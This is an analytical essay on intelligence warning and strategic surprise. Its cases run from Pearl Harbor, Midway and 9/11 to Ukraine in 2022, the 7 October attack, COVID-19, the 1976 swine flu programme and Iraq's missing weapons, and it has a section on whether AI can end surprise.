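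Levite concluded that the quality of the information made the difference, and that scholars had exaggerated the role of misperception. The comparison supports him up to a point, since Nimitz received good information and used it. But he had it only partly because codebreaking had improved. Japan was coordinating several widely separated forces for Midway and had to send many of the orders by radio, whereas the Pearl Harbor force gathered in the remote Kuril Islands and kept radio silence at sea. Midway also required analysis, because the Americans didn't know what the letters "AF" meant until somebody had rebuilt the grid, suspected Midway and found a way to test the idea.

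Betts (1989), in *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy*, disputed the comparison between Pearl Harbor and Midway. Its main weakness is that the United States and Japan had been at war for six months by June 1942. Nimitz already knew that Japan would attack somewhere, and he could send his carriers to sea without fear of starting a war or wrecking negotiations. He also remembered Pearl Harbor, which gave him reason to heed warnings. As the word "scholasticism" in Betts's title suggests, this dispute can depend too much on definitions. If only precise evidence counts as warning, a leader who ignored vague evidence was, by definition, never warned.

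Levite defended his book in the same issue of *International Studies Quarterly*. Other cases partly support him, because they show that being at war does not by itself make people receptive to warnings. The United States was at war when MacArthur's headquarters dismissed the signs of Chinese intervention in Korea, and when analysts dismissed reports of the plans for the Tet offensive. But Korea is also a problem for Levite, because captured Chinese soldiers were excellent evidence and Willoughby still explained them away.

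### Precise warning and a willing listener

Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, combines the two positions in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He argues that governments prevent attacks when they have precise tactical intelligence and decision-makers willing to act on it. He thinks more imagination or cleverer analysis would help much less, and that broad warnings of a growing threat rarely lead anyone to act.

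Leaders can have good reason to do little about a broad warning. Suppose an attack is certain but equally likely at any of twenty places, and, as in the earlier example, a place is worth protecting only if the chance of an attack there is above 10 per cent. The chance at each place is 5 per cent, so protecting any one of them costs more than it saves. A tip that raises the chance at one place to 15 per cent makes that place worth protecting. But if one inexpensive measure would protect all twenty places, the broad warning can be enough to justify it.

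Burkett's (2017) review in the CIA's journal points out that Dahl's theory is hard to refute. Dahl divides prevention into collection, analysis, dissemination and acceptance by policymakers, and counts a breakdown at any of these steps as an intelligence failure. When policymakers reject a warning, he attributes the rejection to the warning's lack of clarity or detail. But after any disaster, somebody can say that the warning should have been more specific. Dahl answers that a surprise does just as much harm whether or not the analysts were right. He is correct, but a government that wants to avoid the next surprise still needs to know whether to change its intelligence service or its leaders.

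#### The plots that failed

Most research on surprise covers attacks that succeeded, so Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, compiled a list of attacks that did not. He used press reports, government statements and court records to find 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and October 2010, excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if nobody carried it out, or if the attack killed none of its intended victims and did no significant damage. Somebody stopped the attackers in 128 cases. They tried and failed in 15 and gave up in 9, and Dahl could not establish the reason in the other 24. His 2013 book extends the list to 227 plots, and Dahl (2021), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of the Department of Homeland Security*, examines 230 thwarted attacks in the United States alone.

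The table shows what helped to stop the 128 plots. Some plots count in more than one row.

| What helped to stop the plot | Domestic plots (89) | Overseas plots (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted communications | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
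| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

The Fort Dix plot is typical of the domestic cases. In January 2006 a group of men took a video to an electronics shop to be copied onto a DVD. An employee saw men in it firing weapons and chanting, and called the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group and watched it for 15 months. It arrested the men in May 2007, after two of them tried to buy machine guns for an attack on an army base in New Jersey. The informants heard the plans directly, so no analyst had to assemble scattered clues.

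Dahl admits that he selected his cases by their outcome. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped stop 74 per cent of the thwarted domestic plots, but without a comparable list of successful attacks, nobody can tell whether such sources were less common in those cases.

In the Belfer Center's *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (2008), Dahl points out that the agencies that failed to prevent the World Trade Center bombing in February 1993 stopped a plot against other New York landmarks a few months later. The FBI had an informant among the second group of plotters, but the same man had informed on the circle around the World Trade Center bombers until the FBI dropped him in 1992. Dahl says the bombing led officials to look for similar groups and listen to what investigators found. The two cases therefore support his claim about receptive decision-makers better than his claim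 about collection.

The list probably also overstates how many attacks the authorities prevented. Dahl includes six men from Lackawanna, New York, who had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in 2001 but were not planning an attack when the FBI arrested them. Terrorists also discuss far more operations than they could carry out. And careless amateurs are the easiest plotters to catch, so the list is weaker evidence about disciplined ones. A tip from the American public, like the shop assistant's report that exposed the Fort Dix group, could not have revealed the Japanese fleet in the Kurils.

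### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Nineteen al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001 and killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry, concluded in 2004 that the most important failure was one of imagination. Analysts had described the growing threat from terrorism before the attacks, and some had raised the possibility of a suicide hijacking. But the commission found that most officials had not understood how great the danger was and so were unwilling to take strong measures. This finding resembles Schelling's complaint about a poverty of expectations.

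In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart blamed organisations, describing a CIA and an FBI that failed to adapt to terrorism after the Cold War. The case of two hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, is strong evidence for her view. The CIA learned in early 2000 that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put them on a watchlist until late August 2001, and the FBI was still looking for them on the day of the attacks. In July 2001 an FBI agent in Arizona had also warned that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. The following month, agents in Minnesota arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student whose behaviour had alarmed his instructors, but nobody connected his arrest to the Arizona warning.

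Dahl thinks both explanations miss the main problem. Officials had plenty of strategic warning about al-Qaeda, but nobody in the government knew the date, targets or method. In the Belfer Center brief, he argues that the intelligence needed to stop the next attack has probably not been collected either. He therefore expects little from the post-2001 reforms, such as the new post of director of national intelligence, and wants more informants and local investigation.

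Dahl is right that nobody could have worked out the plot from the existing files, even by combining them all. But the names of Mihdhar and Hazmi were leads, and agents who followed the two men might have learned some of the missing details. Poor sharing can itself cause a shortage of information, because collectors do not know where to look. Zegart's account may therefore explain why the details Dahl emphasises were missing. How much the agents would have learned is uncertain, since al-Qaeda told most of the hijackers little about the plan until late.

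The commission's point about imagination also survives Dahl's criticism. Airlines could have fitted stronger cockpit doors without knowing the date of an attack or the flights involved. They had not done so, and they trained crews to cooperate with hijackers, because people generally expected hijackers to want to land and negotiate. Strategic warning alone would have given officials who took suicide hijackings seriously a reason to change both practices.

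### Whether artificial intelligence can end surprise

If noise causes most surprises, software that sorts reports quickly and well should prevent many of them. It will help less if the information is missing or if leaders refuse to act. The evidence from 1941 is mixed. The Americans had too few Japanese translators, and they took until 3 December to solve a message of 15 November that asked the consulate in Honolulu to report on ships twice a week. Modern AI would have removed the delay in translation, though not the difficulty of breaking the code. It might also have translated some of the naval messages that nobody read until 1945, but Kahn notes that none of those messages referred specifically to an attack on Pearl Harbor.

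Joel Brenner of MIT, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, doubts that AI will end surprise. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (2025) lists several reasons why analysts often lack adequate data, including legal limits, secrecy between agencies, and deception by an adversary's AI systems. Still, he expects AI to improve planning and short-term political forecasts.

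Brenner (2026) adds in a shorter essay, *Myth of the AI Oracle*, that systems trained on the past will struggle when an adversary does something new. His example is Cuba in 1962, when CIA analysts without recent photographs reasoned that the Soviet Union would not place offensive missiles there because it had never done such a thing before. He also doubts that AI can change a closed mind such as Zeira's. Finally, governments react to one another's moves, so a forecast can change the event it predicts. He thinks even a humanlike AI would have a point of view and could therefore be surprised.

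Brenner's argument about training on the past is the weakest of these. Human analysts also learn from the past, and the CIA's analysts made this same mistake. McCone avoided it by asking what the Soviet Union would gain from putting missiles in Cuba, and an analyst can instruct an AI system to ask the same question. Brenner's argument about missing data is much stronger. A more intelligent system can infer more from the same evidence, but it will still be uncertain if an adversary's preparations leave almost no trace or the adversary has not yet decided what to do.

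Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) are more hopeful in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American research group, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute. They found no AI system that could reliably predict geopolitical crises, because such crises are rare, records are patchy, and leaders can act on impulse. That finding draws on interviews from late 2024, and AI has improved greatly since then. But better software does not create records of events nobody documented, and they expected that collecting such data, though costly, would do more good than further AI research.

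They saw two promising uses for AI: tracking the conditions that make conflict likely and, as soon as a shock occurs, working out what might happen next. Existing models could score a country's instability years ahead, forecast the outcome of an expected event such as an election months ahead, and predict where events would happen days or weeks ahead. Some of the experts they interviewed doubted that the long-range scores were useful, since a minister would know without a model that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

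The two sides largely agree on the value of extra time. Brenner accepts that AI may lengthen warning by hours or days, which can make a large difference. In 1973, Israel needed 24 hours to call up its reserves but had about ten hours' notice. Another 14 hours would have been enough if Meir had acted at once. An earlier response also averts more of the harm, so leaders can act on weaker evidence.

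Dahl's data suggest a smaller gain in preventing terrorism. The research consortium START lists his piece *It's not Big Data, but Little Data, that Prevents Terrorist Attacks*. Intercepted communications, which AI can search quickly, helped to stop only 17 of the 128 thwarted plots in his data. Better software might raise that number, but it could not have analysed the Fort Dix video if the shop assistant had not reported it.

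AI could also make some surprises worse. Officials who trust a system to find every threat may treat the absence of a warning as evidence of safety, as American officials did with MAGIC and Israeli leaders did with their listening devices in Egypt. An agency can reduce this risk by testing how often its system misses the preparations for past attacks, and by telling officials which countries and kinds of communication the system does not cover.

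## Which view explains Ukraine, 7 October and COVID-19

In the winter of 2021 the United States and Britain gave much the same warning to every member of NATO and to Ukraine, and these governments reacted very differently from one another. Historians rarely get such a good comparison. For Pearl Harbor or the 1973 war, they have to guess how other leaders would have interpreted the same reports.

### Ukraine in 2022

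Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), a reconstruction from more than 100 interviews, describes what Washington knew beforehand. Russian troops began massing near the border in September 2021, and anyone could follow part of the build-up on commercial satellite images. Intercepted military messages did not mention an invasion, but some referred to actions that would make little sense without one. By January 2022 the Americans knew that troops would invade from several directions, including Belarus, that airborne forces would land at Hostomel airport outside Kyiv, and that Russia planned to kill President Volodymyr Zelensky.

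For most of this time, American officials had no proof that Vladimir Putin had decided to go ahead. They expected him to decide at the last minute, and he hid the plan even from his foreign minister. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) points out that the officials also got the date wrong. They thought an attack was likely on 20 January, and later told allies it could come on 16 February.

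In November 2021 CIA director William Burns returned from Moscow and told President Joe Biden that Putin was going to invade Ukraine. Biden thought it was time to start planning, whether or not the intelligence was right. Planning takes few resources, so even a modest chance of war justified it.

#### Why Paris and Berlin disagreed

French and German officials saw the same troops and thought Putin was bluffing. A convincing bluff would also need tanks at the border, so the build-up alone could not show whether he would invade. More useful evidence came from preparations that a bluff would hardly require, such as blood supplies near the front and detailed plans for governing Ukraine after a conquest. But to protect their sources, the Americans often hid where their most sensitive intelligence came from. One European foreign minister recalled the message as "You have to take our word for it."

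That minister had believed the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 and was reluctant to believe the Americans again. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, adds that Washington's surprise at the fall of Kabul in August 2021 had further damaged its credibility.

Distrust of this kind can make very good intelligence much less persuasive. Suppose an allied government puts the chance of invasion at 10 per cent, and then Washington reports that Russia has a detailed plan to take Kyiv. If the ally trusts Washington, it might expect such a report before 80 per cent of invasions and only 4 per cent of the time when no invasion is coming. Its estimate then rises to 69 per cent. If the ally thinks there is a one-in-four chance that Washington would issue the report regardless of the truth, the 80 and 4 per cent become 85 and 28 per cent, and its estimate rises only to about 25 per cent.

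The allies also disagreed about Putin's interests. A British defence intelligence official thought the French and Germans had started by asking why Putin would invade, and the British by asking why he wouldn't. According to estimates that a Western service obtained, Moscow expected only 10 per cent of Ukrainians to fight. European analysts noted that this was still about 4 million people, far too many for the force Russia had assembled. Polish intelligence knew that the troops in Belarus were mostly new recruits, short of fuel and ammunition, and took them for a distraction.

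General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later said his services had expected conquering Ukraine to have a "monstrous cost" and had thought Russia had other options. They were right about the cost but assumed that Putin saw it too. American analysts had made the same mistake before the Tet offensive. French military intelligence changed its mind only on the evening before the attack. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, flew into Kyiv that evening for meetings, and Polish intelligence had to help him get out by road.

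Noise explains little of this, because the allies agreed on what the troops were doing. French and German intelligence services were sceptical too, so politicians were not overruling them. Betts's account of leaders who disbelieve warnings therefore fits only if it also covers intelligence services that disbelieve their allies. Missing information is part of the explanation, since these governments had the American conclusions without all the evidence behind them. But their starting beliefs about Putin seem to have mattered at least as much.

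#### Why Kyiv held back

Zelensky also doubted the warning, and he had strong reasons not to act on it publicly. He feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy, and he suspected that Putin wanted this. The war scare is estimated to have cost the economy more than $15 billion. The French and German leaders were also telling him that negotiation could still work.

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wanted martial law so he could move troops into position. On 22 February the security council rejected it and chose a weaker state of emergency. On the evening before the invasion, his generals laid mines off Odesa and ordered some units to move without permission. One general later said they might have faced prosecution if Russia had not invaded. In the first days of the war, Russian troops outnumbered the Ukrainians north of Kyiv by 12 to 1.

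Zaluzhnyi believes the delay did Ukraine serious harm. A general in Ukrainian military intelligence thinks a public alarm would have made millions of people flee and probably lost the country. Both men may be right, because they are considering different measures. Moving brigades towards Kyiv would probably have frightened people less than telling them to prepare for war, but the army could not legally make large movements without top-level approval. Ukraine needed a prearranged response that let commanders redeploy troops without a declaration of martial law.

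#### What accepting the warning achieved

The Americans and British could not stop the invasion, but because they accepted the warning, they had about three months to prepare. They published intelligence about Russian plans before Moscow could offer its own version of events. Gustafson and colleagues report that the intelligence also strengthened the legal case for sanctions and the argument in London for sending anti-tank missiles. On 18 February a Western official briefed Ukraine's military intelligence chief for three hours on the plan to seize Hostomel, which helped the Ukrainians arrange some last-minute defences.

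In The Cipher Brief, a former US intelligence officer judges the response more harshly, noting that the most important sanctions and most of the arms came only after the invasion. The officer was then leading a corporate intelligence team whose warning persuaded the company to move its people in time. The comparison is a little unfair to governments. A company can move its staff without affecting what Russia does next, but a government that imposes its heaviest sanctions early can no longer use them as a threat.

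Help was also limited because American and British analysts wrongly expected Russia to take Kyiv within days or weeks. When Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked the Pentagon for more and better weapons in late 2021, it firmly refused. He compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, whom people pity but do not give expensive medicine. Washington correctly judged that the attack was likely and the potential loss enormous, but it underestimated e, the share of the loss that weapons could avert, and so set the threshold C/(eL) too high. An accurate warning can therefore produce a weak response if officials think the victim is bound to lose.

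### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, about 4,000 attackers led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the border into Israel in some 30 places. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

Israel had excellent information about the method of attack. Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, cites reports that Israeli intelligence had obtained the plan, code-named "Jericho Wall", at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of it, and the intelligence officers of the units along the border received the warning. Soldiers monitoring the border also repeatedly reported that Hamas was studying the fortifications and rehearsing how to breach them. It is still unclear whether civilian officials saw the plan.

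The plan described the method in great detail but gave no date, so it was strategic warning in Davis's sense. Israel could not have kept its border units on full alert for a year. But it could have prepared for a mass breach without calling up the reserves, a step it had needed to take in 1973. According to Wirtz, the army apparently had no plan for responding to a large surprise attack. On 7 October the border units were at half strength because of a religious holiday, and a music festival was taking place nearby.

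On the night before the attack, there were signs that something might happen soon. Hamas members activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards in their phones, which the army and Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, later said they had done before. Senior officers discussed the signs before dawn but did not order a general alert. Noise is a reasonable explanation for the response to the SIM cards, because the same sign had appeared without an attack, but it does not explain well the earlier dismissal of the plan and rehearsals, which pointed directly at what followed.

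Hamas also deceived Israel. Its leaders discussed the attack only through couriers and secure landlines. On lines they knew Israel was monitoring, they talked about a decision not to resume fighting. In Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026), the retired general Roni Numa, who was assigned to investigate the failures, blames reliance on technology. Kahn had made a similar complaint about American trust in MAGIC.

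#### A common mistake or particular officials?

Wirtz explains Israel's failure on 7 October through Handel's paradox. Israeli officers accepted that Hamas had the plan and was training for it, but thought it too weak to succeed. They assumed Hamas would face an alert Israeli army, and were right that it would lose that fight, but they did not ask how far the attackers could get if the army was not ready. Hamas hoped to reach the West Bank and got about halfway.

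Israel had Hamas's plan for the 7 October attack in writing and could watch Hamas practise it, so it did not have to guess which of many reckless plans to prepare for.

Other writers emphasise Israeli attitudes. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and a preference for technology over cultural understanding, and sees all three in 1973 as well. Itai Shapira, a reserve colonel in Israeli military intelligence, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that 7 October was a failure of defence and policy as well as intelligence, and describes a cultural flaw that had lasted for years.

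Many Israelis would rather blame individuals. The heads of the army, military intelligence and Shin Bet at the time of the attack have all left their posts. Critics of Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu also blame his earlier policy of letting Qatari money into Gaza to keep Hamas quiet. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Former IDF chief*, Herzi Halevi, who commanded the army that day, calls the attack a preventable failure but denies that anyone betrayed the country from within.

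Bar-Joseph's case for blaming individuals is strong for 1973. Most of Zeira's senior analysts disagreed with him, so replacing him might have changed the outcome. The analyst who gave the warning in July 2023 also disagreed with more senior officers. But Wirtz finds that nearly all the officials who received such reports dismissed them for the same reason, so replacing any one of them might have changed little in the months before the attack. Blaming individuals is easier to defend for the final night, when a few commanders made the decision and one of them could have ordered an alert.

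The army and Shin Bet published findings from their own inquiries in early 2025. The army admitted that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians and had misjudged what Hamas intended. Shin Bet said it could have prevented the massacre if it had acted differently, but it also pointed to the government's policy towards Hamas. Both organisations had an interest in how the public divided the blame.

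Israel still had no independent state commission in October 2026. *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) reports that Israeli law lets the president of the Supreme Court choose the members of such a commission, but that Netanyahu wants one split between representatives of the coalition and the opposition. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) quotes critics who fear that the delay will lead to lost evidence and confused testimony. A commission could establish who saw Jericho Wall and when, and without that information nobody can fairly say how much of the blame belongs to ministers.

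### COVID-19

Experts had warned of a pandemic for many years before COVID-19 appeared in late 2019. Britain's national risk assessment placed a major health crisis in its top tier of threats in 2010. In 2016 the government tested its readiness in two exercises, Alice and Cygnus, and the final reports found serious gaps. One said that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic.

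British planners mostly expected influenza. In 2018 they rated the impact of an influenza pandemic at five out of five and a newly identified infectious disease at three. The difference mattered because influenza spreads less than COVID-19 through people without symptoms, and doctors already had antiviral drugs for it. Lack of imagination is only part of the explanation, because the government had simulated an outbreak of another coronavirus, MERS, in Exercise Alice and still had not changed its main plan.

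Once the virus was spreading, ministers worried about what a lockdown would do to the economy and how the public would react to masks and restrictions. Waiting for better evidence was also unusually dangerous. If infections double every four days, a government that waits twelve days faces eight times as many. The benefit of a given measure can therefore fall faster than the evidence improves. Larger stocks of protective equipment and plans for mass testing would have cost much less than a lockdown, and the government could have arranged both before anyone had heard of COVID-19.

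Dahl's theory fits the years before 2020 well, because broad warnings led to little preparation. It fits the first months of the pandemic less well, because governments could see the disease filling hospitals in other countries. Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister in those months, admitted in 2023 that he "should have twigged" the danger sooner. But his personal failings cannot explain similar failures elsewhere. *Epidemic Failure* calls it astonishing how few countries responded adequately to recent large outbreaks, and describes the problem as largely systemic.

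#### Grading the parts of a warning

Nikki Ikani, a political scientist at Leiden University, thinks that calling a whole warning process a "success" or "failure" hides where it went wrong. She grades three parts of it separately:

- Analysis concerns whether the service understood the threat accurately and in time.
- Process concerns whether the warning reached the people who could act on it.
- Politics concerns whether those people took it seriously and considered it on its merits, even if they then rejected it.

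Each part receives one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success/failure, significant failure or complete failure. A near success in process, for example, allows minor delays that leave enough time to act. A complete failure in process means the warning did not reach decision-makers in time to be useful. Full success in politics requires decision-makers to accept the warning, consider a response and still have time to avert, reduce or deter the threat.

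| Case | Analysis | Process | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, COVID-19 | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| United States, Russian interference in the 2016 election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success/failure |
| European Union, Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success/failure | Near success | Significant failure |

For COVID-19, Ikani bases the worst grade on poor information sharing between agencies, unstructured scientific advice and groupthink about letting the virus spread in a managed way. She bases the political grade partly on ministers' belief in herd immunity, the protection a population gains once enough people are immune. That belief is closely related to the groupthink, so the two grades partly count the same mistake twice.

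The American case is an example of a failure in process. Dutch intelligence broke into the network of a Russian hacking group in 2014 and told the US National Security Agency in 2015 about the group's intrusion into the Democratic National Committee. The warning passed to an FBI agent, who telephoned the committee and reached a general help desk. An employee who later spoke to him doubted that he was from the FBI and wrote a memo that alarmed nobody. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, a month before WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails.

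The analysis in 2016 seems to have fallen short of full success. American agencies knew early who had broken into the Democratic National Committee's computers, but the CIA did not brief the White House on Putin's order to damage Hillary Clinton's campaign until August, after the stolen emails had appeared. Ordinary espionage can look identical at first to preparation for a public leak, so the agencies could identify the hackers without understanding the threat.

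In the months before Russia annexed Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014, the problem was mainly political. The EU's delegation in Moscow warned in October 2013 that Russia might use Crimea against Ukraine. Its consulate there reported troop movements early in 2014. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers repeatedly warned their colleagues, who dismissed them as hawks. Several member states also had important energy ties with Russia. But scholars misjudged the danger too. In a poll of 905 international relations scholars on the eve of the intervention, only 14 per cent thought it likely.

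Ikani's typology makes it easier to compare the rival views. Wohlstetter's explanation mostly concerns analysis and process, Levite's concerns the information available for analysis, and Betts's concerns politics. But Ikani gives no exact rule for turning evidence into a grade, and another researcher might grade the same case differently. The grades also don't measure whether the response worked. She counts the American warning about Ukraine in 2022 as a success because the Biden administration understood and accepted it, even though Russia still invaded.

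Grønning and Stenslie use a simpler division. In a Type A failure, an intelligence service does not detect a threat or does not communicate a warning. In a Type B failure, policymakers receive the warning and do not act on it. The division is useful because each type needs a different remedy, but Proctor notes that some cases are hard to classify. France's surprise in 2022 was a Type A failure by French intelligence, but it looks like Type B if the American warning counts. The failure before 7 October is Type A if no minister received a warning, even though an analyst inside the service had given one. An intelligence chief who rejects his analysts' warning can make the same mistake as a politician who is reluctant to act on one, but under this division his service gets the blame for failing to warn.

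### Why failures alone cannot settle the argument

Most of the evidence about strategic surprise comes from governments that were surprised. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who wrote about intelligence failures, admitted in his roundtable with colleagues that he had urged others to study successes too but had not done so himself. Without successes for comparison, researchers cannot tell whether something that often precedes a surprise makes one more likely.

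Suppose, for example, that senior officials overruled a worried analyst before 18 of 20 surprises, but also in 160 of 200 crises that ended quietly. Surprise then followed 18 of the 178 overruled warnings, or about 10 per cent, and 2 of the 42 other cases, or about 5 per cent. Overruling the analyst may still be a bad sign, but it is a much weaker one than it would seem from studying the surprises alone.

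Successes are hard to find because governments often keep them secret and because, as Handel noted, they can look like false alarms. It can also be hard to tell whether an apparent success was real. In April 2021, during an earlier Russian build-up near Ukraine, Biden telephoned Putin and offered a summit. Russia soon announced that its exercises were over, and American officials seemed to have defused the threat. After the invasion, they suspected that Putin had already chosen war.

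Researchers have started to study more successes. Grønning and Stenslie's collection covers 16 recent successes and failures, although its contributors had to rely on public information about what intelligence services knew. Bar-Joseph and McDermott's pairs all begin with a surprise, and Friedman warns that this may give too negative a picture of leaders' psychology. Dahl's list of thwarted plots has the opposite bias.

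Researchers would get a better sample by choosing dangerous situations regardless of how they ended. They could, for example, take every occasion between 1950 and 1990 on which a country massed troops near a neighbour's border. Many archives from that period are now open, and the potential attacker's records could help show whether it had intended to attack and changed its mind, or had never intended to attack.

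For each case, researchers would use documents from before the outcome to record how precise the evidence was, how many reports competed with it, who received a warning, and what downsides leaders expected from responding. Ideally the people judging these documents would not know what happened next. That would be almost impossible for Pearl Harbor, so little-known crises would be more useful than famous ones.

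If Wohlstetter is right, governments with equally precise evidence should be surprised more often when they have more competing reports. If Levite and Dahl are right, precise evidence should do the most to prevent surprise, though Dahl would add that it helps only when leaders are receptive. If Betts is right, governments with good warning should still often fail to prepare, especially when preparing carries political risks. Bar-Joseph and McDermott would expect different officials to reach different decisions even when the evidence and political risks were similar. The American warning of 2021 went to about thirty governments, so historians can make some of these comparisons within a single crisis once those governments' records open.

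## False alarms and the cost of acting on weak warnings

In most of the cases so far, a government did too little. A government that acted on weaker warnings would probably catch some attacks it would otherwise miss, but it would also respond more often to threats that did not exist. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq did not have.

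Christoph Meyer, who studied how warnings persuade, thinks research on surprise neglects over-reaction. Most of it concerns under-reaction, and it usually recommends more warnings, more receptive leaders and earlier action. Meyer fears this advice would lead first to expensive over-reaction and then to paralysis, because governments would receive more warnings than they could act on. He points out that nobody knows which kind of failure is more common.

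### Fewer misses, more false alarms

If the quality of the evidence stays the same, a government can miss fewer attacks only by accepting more false alarms. Suppose again that 10 weeks in 1,000 lead to an attack, and that analysts grade each week's evidence. Strong evidence appears in 3 attack weeks and 3 quiet weeks, moderate evidence in 3 attack weeks and 17 quiet weeks, and weak evidence in 3 attack weeks and 180 quiet weeks. The remaining attack comes with no evidence. Each timely response to an attack averts a loss of 10. In the table, the net benefit is the loss averted minus the cost of all the responses.

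| Government responds to | Attacks met | Attacks missed | False alarms | Net benefit if a response costs 1 | Net benefit if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence only | 3 | 7 | 3 | 24 | 29.4 |
| Strong or moderate evidence | 6 | 4 | 20 | 34 | 57.4 |
| Any evidence | 9 | 1 | 200 | −119 | 69.1 |

A leader who responds to any evidence misses only one attack. If each response costs 1, the country would still be better off if he never responded, but if each costs 0.1, his policy is the best of the three. Weak evidence here means a 1.6 per cent chance of attack, which is above the 1 per cent threshold for a response that costs 0.1 but below the 10 per cent threshold for one that costs 1. Advice to be "more receptive" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the response.

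### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 recruits at Fort Dix, an army camp in New Jersey, began to fall ill with influenza. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found swine flu in him and three others, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught it. The virus resembled the one experts blamed for the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies to the Fort Dix virus.

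*The Swine Flu Affair*, Neustadt and Fineberg's 1978 study for the US health secretary, describes what officials did next. The CDC's outside advisers met on 10 March. Most privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but they did not argue about these figures at the meeting. David Sencer, the CDC's director, then recommended vaccinating the whole population. He wrote that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month.

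By July no further cases had appeared anywhere in the world, and most specialists thought the danger was receding. But the assistant health secretary, Theodore Cooper, told Ford only that a pandemic was still possible and that its probability was unknown. Officials had never given Ford a probability, so there was no estimate they could lower to prompt him to reconsider.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people died after receiving the vaccine at the same clinic in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended their programmes. A CDC official pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day. Laboratory tests cleared the vaccine. The CDC could have published that death rate beforehand, since a programme of this size was bound to produce such coincidences.

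The next alarm was genuine. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a sometimes fatal nerve disorder that causes paralysis. More cases followed, and the government suspended the programme on 16 December. By then 45 million people had been vaccinated, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). J. Donald Millar had run the programme under Sencer.

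In the autumn of 1976, doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs. A national survey, *Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program, United States* (1979), found 1,098 people who developed the disorder between that October and January, of whom 532 had recently been vaccinated. It estimated just under one extra case for every 100,000 vaccinations, which implies about 400 extra cases. Neustadt and Fineberg's figure of one death for every 2 million vaccinations implies about 20 deaths. CDC's *Historical Vaccine Concerns* reports that the Institute of Medicine confirmed the increased risk in 2003, though scientists still do not know its cause.

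The decision in March was better than this outcome suggests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a pandemic would have killed 50,000 Americans and that vaccinating 40 million people beforehand would have saved 5,000 of them. Weighing only the 20 deaths from the vaccine against the 5,000 averted, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.4 per cent. Even the lowest of the advisers' private estimates was five times that.

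### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably held between 100 and 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Investigators searched Iraq after the invasion and found no significant stockpiles and no renewed nuclear programme. The presidential inquiry, the WMD Commission, concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about these weapons.

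The analysts were partly trying not to repeat an earlier failure. In November 1990 they had seen no organised nuclear programme in Iraq and did not expect it to have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, it was reasonable for them to suspect that Iraq was still hiding weapons. But the suspicion gradually became a presumption, until analysts were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had none.

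Most agencies relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they thought were for uranium centrifuges. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002) includes a dissent from the State Department's intelligence bureau, which thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq had made so little effort to hide the purchases.

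The evidence for mobile biological weapons plants was even weaker. Nearly all of it came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also found a form of Grabo's false confirmation in the president's daily intelligence articles, which could repeat one source's claims day after day. Another review, published by the CIA, blames a tendency in technical analysis to put "bits and pieces together as evidence of coherent programs".

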